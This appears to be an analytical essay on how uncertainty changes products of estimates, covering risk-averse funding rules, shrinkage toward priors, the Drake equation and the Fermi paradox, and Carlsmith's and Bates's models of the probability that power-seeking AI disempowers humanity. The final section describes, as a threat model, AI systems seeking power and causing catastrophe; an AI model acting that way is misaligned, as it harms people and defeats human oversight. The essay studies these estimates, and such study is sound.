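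Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, published by Rethink Priorities, uses a lognormal distribution for the range of welfare a shrimp can experience compared with a human. The distribution has a 90% interval from 0.01 to 2 and is clipped at 5. This upper clip affects only 1.3% of the distribution but lowers the mean by about a seventh, from about 0.52 to about 0.44.

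### Acting on the mean anyway

Even if the mean is accurate, a funder still has to decide whether to act on it. The simplest argument for doing so is that the programme's effect is itself a change in a probability, so averaging over the uncertainty gives the overall chance that the $10 million prevents a catastrophe, which is 13 in a million. Someone who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens should be indifferent between a reduction known to be 13 in a million and an uncertain one that averages 13 in a million. On this view, it doesn't matter that a few outcomes account for most of the average.

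One remaining objection is that 13 in a million is a very small chance. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao concedes that the usual arguments for maximising expected value don't rule out risk-averse alternatives, and offers a new argument. Zhao argues that each decision belongs to a larger series, and that over a long enough series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always choosing the option with the highest expected value. If the whole series should guide each choice, each choice should maximise expected value.

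Making many grants helps less here than in most areas of charity. If a funder makes many grants like the running example, each with independent uncertainty, their average effect converges at the same rate as a simulation. 100 grants leave a relative standard error of 86%, and getting to 12% takes 5,000 grants and $50 billion. Uncertainty about the probability of an AI catastrophe would never average out, because that probability is the same for every grant. Even if all 5,000 grants performed as expected and their effects added up, the chance that they prevented a catastrophe would be 6.5%. Zhao's series can include decisions of every kind, which makes the argument stronger, but a funder who specialises in AI risk will most likely never see the average benefit realised.

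Refusing to act on the mean also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties. Their argument starts with a sure reward and offers a series of trades, each of which very slightly lowers the chance of winning and makes the prize vastly larger. Someone who accepts every trade ends up with a minute chance of something enormous, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because they turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third option is to say that each trade is an improvement but the last prospect is no better than the first, which rejects the principle that "better than" is transitive. Maximising expected value is reckless in this sense if there is no limit to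 how valuable an outcome can be. The 13 in a million chance in the running example is far larger than the chances that make recklessness look absurd, and people take risks of that size seriously when they buy insurance or wear a seat belt.

### Risk-averse rules and small probabilities

At $4,000 a life, $10 million would save about 2,500 people if given to GiveWell's top charities, but would almost certainly save nobody if given to the programme. Many people feel that this should count against the programme, even though it would save about 43 times as many lives in expectation. Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities tests several rules that allow for this feeling, and the results depend heavily on which risk the donor wants to avoid.

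Some donors want to avoid making no difference or making things worse. One rule for them ranks the possible results of a donation from worst to best and gives extra weight to the worst. A variant gives bad results extra weight in proportion to how bad they are. Under both rules, a donation has value only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Under a third rule, any reduction in risk has value, but pessimistic estimates of the reduction get more weight because its size is uncertain. Other donors mainly want to avoid the worst states of the world. The rule for them, based on the philosopher Lara Buchak's work, gives extra weight to futures in which a catastrophe occurs.

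The table shows some results for existential risk projects whose benefits last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. The riskier project has a higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Scores are orders of magnitude of benefit per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000 units. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between rules, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

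| Rule | Riskier project | Safer project | Against Malaria Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Extra weight on the worst-ranked results | −5 | −3 | 1 |
| Extra weight in proportion to badness | −5 | −2 | 1 |
| Mild caution about the size of the reduction | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Strong caution about the size of the reduction | −5 | 4 | 1 |
| Extra weight on the worst states of the world | 4 | 3 | 1 |
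| The same, with strong caution about uncertain probabilities | −4 | 3 | 1 |

The safer project scores well under every rule except the two that require a donation to prevent a catastrophe by itself. Under those two, even slight risk aversion makes the riskier project worse than doing nothing, while the safer project becomes worse than doing nothing only when risk aversion is moderate. A donor who maximises expected value would accept a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people in place of saving 10 for certain. According to Duffy, if a donor requires at least a 3% chance, the ranking rule excludes every existential risk project in the comparison. Many of the model's inputs are guesses, and it covers only small amounts of money spent at one time, so the exact scores matter less than how much they change with the donor's attitude to risk.

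The programme in the running example can't backfire, so it does better. Suppose the donor's rule raises the chance of success to a power, which is a simple way to make small chances count for less. Insisting on 3% instead of 1% corresponds to a power of about 1.3. The programme's 13-in-a-million chance of success then counts as 0.38 in a million, and its cost per life rises from about $93 to about $3,100, close to that of GiveWell's top charities. If the donor insists on 5%, the cost per life is about $39,000, far more than the charities'.

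A cruder alternative is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but the funder must then decide what counts as a single bet. With a threshold of one in 10,000, a funder would reject one $10 million programme, at 13 in a million, but accept ten of them together, at 130 in a million. Two funders with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions because one of them makes larger grants. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends thresholds against the separate charge of timidity. It answers the series of trades by applying the discount twice, assuming that each change in probability is itself below the threshold. That may resolve the paradox, but the funder still has no rule for grouping the grants.

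Ignoring the best outcomes of the estimate has a milder effect than ignoring a small chance of success. In the running example, leaving out the contribution of the best 1% of outcomes would lower the mean from 13 to about 7.8 in a million, and leaving out that of the best 5% would lower it to 4.3. The programme would still cost less than $300 per expected life saved. A log-spread of 3 would be more worrying, because the best 1% would then account for three-quarters of the mean.

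### Shrinking the estimate towards a prior

The third response is to question the estimate itself. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, objected to donors who multiply rough guesses together and treat the result as the expected value. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the average rating, 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. By that formula, three five-star reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

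The imaginary reviews act as a *prior*, a distribution of what to expect before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's version. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. For lognormal quantities, the same formula applies to the logarithms.

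The following calculation assumes that the prior has a log-spread of 1, the estimate's error has a log-spread of 2.08, and the estimate is 100 times the prior median.

- The weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + 2.08²), or about 0.19.
- The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, and 0.19 of that is about 0.87.
- The adjusted median is exp(0.87), or about 2.4 times the prior median.

The adjusted distribution has a log-spread of 0.90, so its mean is about 3.6 times the prior median. Suppose a typical $10 million programme in the field lowers the risk by 0.015 in a million, a hundredth of the median estimate for the programme in our running example. The adjusted mean would then be about 0.05 in a million, and the cost per life saved would rise from $93 to about $22,500. At that cost, GiveWell's charities would save far more lives per dollar.

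Shrinkage is most justified when a funder chooses among many projects. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, by Luke Muehlhauser, explains that picking the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint even when the estimates are unbiased, because that option's error is likely to be large and positive. If 20 programmes are equally good and each estimate has an error with a log-spread of 2.08, the programme with the highest estimate will typically look about 44 times as good as it is. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) treats Karnofsky's adjustment as an earlier proposal to deal with this problem, although Karnofsky hadn't mentioned the curse directly.

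Karnofsky also used the method against Pascal's muggings. Suppose the value of ordinary actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100, so larger claims count for less. A donor who only assumed a 99.99% chance that the claim was worthless would still give in to a large enough claim. For the same reason, Karnofsky criticised donors who multiply an optimistic estimate by 10% or 20% to be safe, since the right discount depends on how weak the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior.

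These results depend on the prior, and people disagree about priors as much as about the original factors. If the prior in the worked case had a log-spread of 2 instead of 1, the estimate would shrink to about 9 times the prior median, and with a log-spread of 3, to about 22 times. David Barry, a commenter on GiveWell's post, found a similar sensitivity for health charities. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed this was at the edge of the best 5% of charities. The typical cost was about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of charities spanned four orders of magnitude, but $260 if they spanned only one.

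How much an extreme estimate should shrink also depends on the shape of the prior. Toby Ord, who later co-wrote the Fermi paradox paper, agreed in the comments that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, but thought a lognormal prior was wrong for Pascal's muggings. A prior with a heavier tail would give enormous effects more probability and shrink extreme estimates less. Karnofsky replied that lognormal priors were more reasonable in such cases than Ord believed, and that most of his argument didn't depend on them. For estimates about the distant future, a commenter on *Rethink's CURVE Sequence* pointed out that errors may grow with the time horizon, but the range of plausible true effects may grow just as fast, in which case estimates over longer horizons wouldn't need to shrink more.

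Neither Karnofsky nor Amodei wanted donors to use the formula routinely. Karnofsky thought nobody could write down a good prior for charities and that informed intuition would often do better. Amodei thought the mathematics showed that explicit estimates mislead, and doubted that anyone could quantify the inputs well enough to correct them. Another commenter, Jonah S., answered that intuition is often insensitive to differences of several orders of magnitude, which matter most when comparing ways to reduce catastrophic risks. That seems right for AI risk, where few people have a reliable feel for the difference between one in a million and one in 100,000.

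All of this treats the spread as measurement error. The intervals in the running example instead describe what the estimator believes about each factor after considering the evidence, which may already include how rarely such programmes succeed. If it does, shrinking the estimate again would count that evidence twice.

A wider spread has opposite effects under the two interpretations. If the spread describes the estimator's beliefs, widening the interval for w from 10 to 30 times either side triples the mean. If the spread is measurement error, the same change reduces the adjusted median in the worked case from 2.4 to 1.8 times the prior median. A funder can find out which applies by asking how the estimator chose the medians and whether seeing the results of 50 similar programmes would change them. If it would, the estimate still needs some shrinkage.

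## The Drake equation recalculated with distributions

The best-known dispute over multiplying uncertain factors concerns life on other planets. In 1961, the astronomer Frank Drake proposed an equation for estimating the number of detectable civilisations. The table lists its seven factors and the range Sandberg and colleagues gave each.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars formed in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
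| fp | Share of stars that have planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Share of habitable planets where life begins | almost 0 to 1 |
| fi | Share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Share of intelligent species that send detectable signals | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they keep sending them | 100 to 10 billion |

The first six factors give the rate at which signalling civilisations appear. Multiplying that rate by L, the average time a civilisation keeps signalling, gives the number active at any time. If one appears every 1,000 years and each signals for 10,000 years, ten are active at any time.

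The galaxy has 100 billion stars or more, so even modest values in the Drake equation seem to fill it with civilisations, yet astronomers have found none. This is called the Fermi paradox. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, but Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox* points out that he never made the argument that bears his name. Others have tried to explain the lack of evidence by supposing that civilisations hide, lose interest in space or destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues think it needs no special explanation, because the confident expectation that other civilisations exist came from multiplying point estimates.

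### Why the average does not give the chance of an empty galaxy

Their invented case of nine factors between 0 and 0.2 shows the problem. With every factor fixed at 0.1, each star has a one in a billion chance of intelligent life, and the chance that all 100 billion stars lack it is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e^(−100) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

If each of the nine factors is fixed at a single value, an empty galaxy is almost impossible. Letting the factors vary over their ranges raises that chance to 21%, although the mean number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations.

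The two answers differ because the chance of an empty galaxy falls exponentially as the expected number of civilizations, N, rises. The chance is about e^(−N), which is 90% when N is 0.1, 37% when N is 1 and 0.005% when N is 10. Raising N from 100 to 50,000 makes almost no difference, since the chance is already practically zero.

In the nine-factor case, the number of civilisations, N, can be as high as 51,200, but half of the draws give fewer than about 9 and a quarter give fewer than 1. The high draws raise the mean to 100. They can't offset the low draws' effect on the chance that the galaxy is empty, because that chance can't fall below 0% however large N is.

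Scott Alexander, in *SSC Journal Club*, gives a simpler version with a single coin toss. Heads means 10 billion alien civilisations and tails means none, so the average is 5 billion. Yet an empty sky would not be puzzling, because it had a 50% chance.

Sandberg and colleagues mostly report the chance that N, the expected number of civilisations, is below 1, which is close to the chance that the galaxy is empty. A galaxy with an N of 0.5 still has a 39% chance of containing at least one civilisation, and one with an N of 2 has a 14% chance of containing none. In the nine-factor case, N is below 1 in about 25% of draws, while the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%. The gap is smaller for the real equation because its results spread over so many orders of magnitude that few fall near 1.

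### Two sets of inputs for the real equation

Sandberg and colleagues first listed the published values for each factor, then drew one value at random from each list and multiplied them. Each product, called a *synthetic estimate*, might combine one author's rate of star formation with another's lifetime for civilisations. The synthetic estimates have a mean of 53 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 100, and 30% of them are below 1.

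Many of the published values behind that 30% are little more than guesses, so it is not a measurement. Sandberg and colleagues chose them because such values probably lean optimistic, as sceptics about alien life seldom publish a number. Even so, combining them at random leaves a good chance that the galaxy is empty. Random combination also ignores any link between one author's estimates for different factors, so some of the resulting products are ones no single author would accept.

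The second analysis uses the ranges in the table and treats every factor except fl as log-uniform. It gives a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, a median of 0.32 and a 52% chance of fewer than one. The chance of fewer than one in the observable universe is 38%.

The product-of-means rule gives nearly the same mean without a simulation. The seven means are about 21.5, 0.39, 0.39, 0.5, 0.145, 0.215 and 540 million, and they multiply to roughly 28 million. Multiplying the seven medians gives 2,000, which would make an empty galaxy almost impossible. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) cites the result and says that multiplying seven rough estimates leaves an uncertainty of many orders of magnitude, rather than giving an order-of-magnitude estimate.

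Most of that uncertainty comes from fl, the share of habitable planets where life begins. To model it, Sandberg and colleagues started from the number of times life would be expected to begin on one planet, k, which is a rate per unit of volume per year multiplied by the volume and time available. The chance that life begins at least once is then

fl = 1 − e^(−k)

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives k a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a spread of 50 orders of magnitude. The available time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude, and the volume by more than 20, since life might need a whole ocean or only pockets of brine in ice. The rate is uncertain by more than 100 orders of magnitude, because the first replicating molecule may have needed a long sequence of parts to fall into the right order by chance.

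With a spread this wide, fl is close to 1 in about half of the draws, meaning life begins on nearly every habitable planet, and close to 0 in the other half. It falls between 1% and 99% in only about 2% of draws. The other factors matter less. If life always began, about 10% of draws would still give fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy. When Sandberg and colleagues kept only fl uncertain and fixed every other factor at an optimistic value, they still found a 41% chance of fewer than one.

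Later attempts to reproduce the second analysis came close but did not match it. Lumina, a modelling software company, got 48% for the galaxy and could not explain the difference even after reading the original code. Baak and Snoek also got 48% for the galaxy, but 26% for the observable universe instead of 38%, in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026).

The discrepancy probably comes from a difference in units. In Lumina's formula, 50 is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of k, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude. The model then gives 48% for the galaxy and 26% for the universe. With 50 orders of magnitude, it gives 52% and 39%, with a median of 0.32, matching the published results. The difference barely affects the conclusion about the galaxy, but it changes the answer for the universe by a third.

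### What the absence of aliens changes

None of these figures take into account that we have not observed aliens. Sandberg and colleagues then updated them on this absence, and the result depended on how much the absence rules out. Checking about 1,000 stars without finding a signal raises the chance of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy from 52% to 53%. Failing to find any civilisation that uses the energy of a whole galaxy raises it to 66%. If a long-lived civilisation would usually have settled the galaxy by now, the lack of any settlement near us raises it to 99.6%.

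The update changes the most uncertain factors most. If we discard every draw in the second analysis that gives one or more civilisations in the galaxy, the median of k falls by about 32 orders of magnitude, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls only from a million years to roughly 300,000. A small product must have at least one small factor, and a factor that might plausibly be 10⁻⁴⁰ is much more likely to be the small one than a factor whose whole range covers eight orders of magnitude.

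Robin Hanson calls whatever makes visible civilisations so rare the *Great Filter*. Humanity has already passed the filter if it lies in the origin of life, but has poor prospects if it lies in the survival of technological civilisations. Seeing no other civilisations mostly changes the estimate for the origin of life, so it is only weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived. Sandberg and colleagues add that a filter in the past does not make the future safe, and that their result could reverse if the early steps were less uncertain than the lifetime of civilisations.

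The result also depends on treating the factors as independent. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, had already shown how much this can matter. They split the path to a civilisation visible across the universe into three probabilities:

- r, that a suitable planet develops primitive life;
- s, that primitive life leads to a civilisation like ours;
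- q, that such a civilisation goes on to become visible everywhere.

Nobody has seen such a civilisation among perhaps 10²² planets, so the product r × s × q must be very small. Verendel and Häggström asked what finding primitive life on another planet would imply for q, which stands for humanity's prospects. When the three probabilities were independent, the discovery lowered the expected value of q, because it showed that r was not tiny and so s or q had to be. This held whether each probability had a uniform or a log-uniform distribution.

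Verendel and Häggström then made the three probabilities equal to each other, as if some universes favour complexity at every stage and others at none. Finding primitive life now raised the expected value of q, because evidence that one step is easy was evidence that all of them are. They thought perfect correlation was too extreme an assumption, but proved that the reversal still occurs when independent values get a small weight. Sandberg and colleagues also examined correlations and doubted that these would overturn their analysis. That seems fair for the chance of an empty galaxy, since one very small factor is enough to make that chance high. It is less reassuring for the claim about humanity's future, because a correlation can reverse the direction of the update.

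### Objections to the low values

In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, a December 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fodor argues that the method is biased towards an empty galaxy. Several factors are shares that cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so extra uncertainty mostly extends their range downwards. For example, if chemists thought of a new way for life to begin, a modeller might become less sure of fl and widen its range, which would lower the estimated chance of life even though life would have one more way to start.

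A commenter replied that multiplying probabilities is not biased, since that is how to calculate the chance that several things all happen. The probabilities of alternative routes to life should be added instead. If one route produces life on a millionth of habitable planets, discovering a second cannot bring the total below a millionth. Fodor's example is therefore a good objection to widening the range when a new route is found, but not to multiplication itself. Another commenter thought the lack of a lower limit was the point. The silence is only paradoxical if we can rule out very low values for every factor, and at present we can't.

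Fodor's criticism of the published values is harder to answer. Of the six very low estimates that he could trace, four did not match their sources. In one case, the cited table gave 10%. In another, a figure for the share of all stars with communicating civilisations was used as an estimate of fi, which the original author had put at 0.1. These errors weaken the synthetic estimates, but Fodor did not check the high values, so he can't say in which direction the literature as a whole is wrong. The errors do not directly affect the second analysis, because Sandberg and colleagues chose its ranges themselves.

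Fodor mainly objects that the second analysis treats fl differently from the other factors and gives little reason for a spread of 50. His replication put the chance that we are alone at 47% for the galaxy and 26% for the universe. When he made fl log-uniform, with limits from the literature and a few outliers removed, the chance for the universe fell to 0.004%, while the chance for the galaxy hardly changed, at 50%.

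Other modellers have found the same pattern. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, submitted to the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, De Visscher (2020) narrowed the distribution of k on pragmatic grounds. Extremely low values imply that life needed a multiverse far larger than anything we can observe, and he considers such theories untestable. He also ran a case with a low and wide distribution to test how much his results depended on that choice. The table compares the chance of fewer than one civilisation under different assumptions about fl.

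| Model | Assumption about fl | Galaxy | Observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues | k has a spread of 50 orders of magnitude | 52% | 38% |
| Fodor | Log-uniform, limits from the literature | 50% | 0.004% |
| Fodor, preferred values | Log-uniform from 1% to 100% | 6% | about 0% |
| Lumina | Fixed at 16% | 17% | not reported |
| Lumina | Beta distribution with a mean of 9% | 23% | not reported |
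| De Visscher, main case | Median 13%, k has a log-spread of 7.5 | 36% | 0.13% |
| De Visscher, low and wide | Median 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, k has a log-spread of 20 | 95% | 70% |

The models also differ in other ways. For example, Fodor's preferred values include habitable moons, and De Visscher's main case gives biological civilisations a median lifetime of only 1,000 years and also counts artificial intelligences. An empty galaxy is still a serious possibility in every row, although 6% is much less striking than 52%. That result follows mostly from ordinary uncertainty about several factors. An empty universe is likely only if fl can be extremely small, so that result nearly restates one assumption about the origin of life.

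### Evidence about how easily life begins

Fodor bases his lower limit of 1% for fl on how early life appeared on Earth. Microscopic fossils suggest that life began within about a billion years of the planet's formation, which would be a surprising coincidence if the process were slow. He cites an analysis by Lineweaver and Davis that puts the probability of life beginning on a similar planet at 13% or more, with 95% confidence.

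One commenter objected that this analysis nearly assumes its conclusion. It starts with a uniform distribution for the probability, which gives only a one in 1,000 chance that the probability is below 0.1%. Life's early start favours "life always begins quickly" over any other hypothesis by less than two to one. Such weak evidence could not overcome a prior that gave substantial weight to very low values.

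A selection effect also complicates what we can infer from life's early start on Earth. Intelligence took billions of years to evolve here, and a planet stays habitable for a limited time, so observers can exist only where life began early enough to leave time for them. They would tend to find an early start in their own past even if life were rare. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) address this problem by conditioning on everything an observer knows, and conclude that life's early start does not rule out low estimates of how common life is.

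The all-or-nothing shape that Sandberg and colleagues gave fl has some independent support. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) starts with a chemist who has an unknown compound and a row of beakers of water. Before the first test, the chemist should expect the compound to dissolve in nearly all of the beakers or nearly none, and would be surprised by an even split. Haldane proposed a distribution of this shape in 1932, with most of its weight near 0 and 1, and astronomers have since applied it to planets and life. This supports putting little weight on middling values, but not a spread of 50 orders of magnitude.

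Baak and Snoek object instead that the model leaves out the one civilisation we know about. The Drake equation counts every civilisation, including ours, so they think a set of inputs that makes humanity's existence nearly impossible should lose credibility. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). They discard every draw with n below 0.051, where that chance is under 5%. The chance of fewer than one civilisation in the galaxy then falls from 48% to 32%, and the chance for the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%.

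Researchers have long disputed whether humanity counts as evidence in this way. Verendel and Häggström left it out of their calculation because anyone who asks the question must have evolved, however rare that is. Baak and Snoek compare humanity's existence to a coin that has landed heads many times in a row. The run is evidence that the coin is biased even though it has already happened, and they argue that life on Earth should count in the same way. But the comparison leaves out what makes the problem hard, because nobody needs a run of heads to exist and examine the coin. If Baak and Snoek are right, the chance of an empty galaxy remains substantial, but the chance of an empty universe mostly disappears, as it does with a narrower distribution for fl.

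### When the argument carries over

These objections don't affect the reasoning behind the nine-factor case. If one person has promised to pay a dollar for every civilisation in that imaginary galaxy, they should expect to pay $100 whether the factors are fixed at 0.1 or spread between 0 and 0.2. If another person has bet that the galaxy is empty, they have almost no chance of winning with the fixed factors but a 21% chance with the spread ones. Replacing point estimates with distributions of the same mean changes the answer only for the person who cares about a threshold, in this case whether there are any civilisations at all.

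The same test applies to anyone who uses the method for AI risk, as forecasters have done to estimate the probability of catastrophe. In the running example, the 18% chance of reducing risk for less than $100 million per basis point depends on the whole distribution, but the expected reduction in risk depends only on the mean.

Distributions therefore need not shrink an estimate of risk reduction, even though they made aliens seem less likely. In the running example, where the point estimates were medians, they raise the expected reduction from 1.5 to 13 in a million.

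## The same method applied to the probability of AI catastrophe

The first factor in the running example, the probability of an AI catastrophe, can itself be calculated as a product of probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) described six steps by which humanity could permanently lose control of the world to AI systems by 2070. His model is *conjunctive*, meaning that the outcome occurs only if every step does. He considered AI systems that plan ahead, understand what power over people would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

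| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
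| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The steps are closely related, but multiplying the probabilities is correct because each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and thought the total should be a percentage point or two higher to allow for routes to catastrophe that don't fit the six steps. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps.

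Developments since then have largely settled the first two steps. In late 2026, AI systems outperform the best humans at some kinds of mathematics and software work, and companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. It is harder to tell how well these systems understand what they could gain from power over people. Setting both steps to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged raises the product from 5.1% to 9.9%. Even that figure is dated, because the 40% for the third step allowed for up to 50 years of progress in making AI safe, and capable agents arrived within about five years.

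### Combining the answers of 42 people

Carlsmith mentions trying a rough simulation with high and low values for each step, but his 5% comes from six point estimates. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, replaced them with probability distributions. Bates, a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, took the title and method from Sandberg and colleagues' paper on the Fermi paradox. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the essay later won a $25,000 third prize in that contest, which had 135 entries, and that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

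Bates surveyed readers of three websites where AI risk is a common topic. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed the six-step model, but Bates removed the first step by assuming that AGI already exists and added a step to exclude cases where someone deliberately uses AGI to cause a catastrophe. An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues the goals its developers intended.

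| Question, assuming the earlier answers are yes | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will people have strong incentives to build AGI and use it? | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Will aligned AGI be much harder to build at first than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive? | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Will nobody deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task? | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| Will AGI receive inputs that let it do a lot of damage? | 85.1% | 85.9% |
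| Will it go on to disempower roughly all of humanity? | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Would that be an existential catastrophe? | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six answers | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability, when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Most of the difference between the experts and the whole group comes from the fifth question, whether people could contain a misaligned AGI.

The averages in the table are *geometric means of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% means odds of 0.25 and 80% means odds of 4. The geometric mean of these two odds is the square root of their product, which is 1, or a probability of 50%. For 42 forecasts, it is the 42nd root of the product of their odds, which equals the exponential of the average log odds. The calculation doesn't work for forecasts of 0% or 100%, so Bates changed those to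 1% and 99%.

The simulation then produced 5,000 synthetic estimates, each the product of six answers drawn at random from the respondents. The results were:

- a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%;
- an arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of 9.65%;
- about half of the simulated worlds with a risk below 3%;
- about 5% of them with a risk of 50% or more.

Bates concluded that the risk of AI catastrophe is more likely than not below 3%, and that the true risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think.

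The low results occur because a single low answer makes the whole product low. If four answers are 60% and a fifth is 10%, the product can't exceed 1.3%, even if the sixth is 100%. Only 19 of the survey's roughly 250 answers were below 10%, and they came from ten respondents. But six answers are drawn for each synthetic estimate, so nearly two in five estimates include at least one answer below 10%.

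The 1.6% therefore depends heavily on a few answers. When a commenter asked about outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, about four at each end, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. Forecasting groups sometimes trim this way, and there is a reasonable case for it here because some respondents may have misread a question or spent little time on it, though others may have had good reasons for a very low answer. After trimming, only the answers about containment still varied by an order of magnitude.

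The general pattern depended less on whose estimates were used. When Bates used only the experts' answers, the probability of catastrophe was below 3% in 35% to 40% of the simulated worlds. The share was in the same range when Bates used the estimates of Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report, after multiplying their odds by 1.5 to match the Future Fund's overall figure. Bates calls that adjustment ad hoc.

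All of these checks use answers from people who have engaged closely with AI risk, and other groups give very different numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. The tournament's questions differ from Bates's, so the levels are not comparable, but the gap between the two groups is about eightfold. A simulation that resamples one group's answers can't capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of group.

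### Why the estimate fell from 18.7% to 1.6%

The essay presents 18.7% as the estimate without uncertainty and 1.6% as the estimate with it, but Bates also averaged at a different stage for each. He got 18.7% by averaging the answers to each question and then multiplying the averages, and 1.6% by multiplying first and then averaging the 5,000 products. A commenter suggested trying both orders with arithmetic means, and the two results were almost the same.

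| Order of calculation | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average each question, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.74% |
| Multiply, then average the synthetic estimates | 1.6% | 9.65% |

The two arithmetic means are nearly equal because the simulation draws each answer independently, so the product-of-means rule applies. Bates attributes the small remaining gap to missing survey answers. Allowing for uncertainty barely changed the expected probability. The fall comes from the choice of average, since it disappears when both figures are arithmetic means.

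A two-step example shows how the geometric mean of odds produces such a fall. Suppose two people estimate the probability of each step, one at 99% and the other at 20%. The geometric mean of odds for each step is 83%, and multiplying the two steps gives 69%. Sampling an estimate for each step separately and multiplying them gives four equally likely products, 98%, 20%, 20% and 4%, whose geometric mean of odds is only 37%. The arithmetic mean gives 35% whether the averaging is done before or after the multiplication.

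The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to values close to 0% or 100%. Most answers to the individual questions were high, and the ones near 100% pull each question's average up. Most of the products are low, and the ones near 0% pull their average down. The gap between 18.7% and 1.6% reflects both effects, which is why the arithmetic mean lies between them.

Another commenter pointed out that the simulation's results rule out 1.6% as the overall chance of catastrophe. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk is above 35%. Even if the risk were zero in all the others, the overall chance would be at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%.

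The choice of average mattered for the contest because the Future Fund regarded a move from 15% to below 7% as a major change of view, and a move to below 3% as a larger one. An estimate of 1.6% would have been a radical departure from the fund's position, while 9.65% is within the range the fund already considered reasonable.

### Which average to use

There are good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds when combining forecasts from different people. It was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median in two large tests, and it is the only method under which a group responds to new evidence as a single consistent forecaster would. One commenter quoted a summary of this evidence by a researcher who usually recommends the method.

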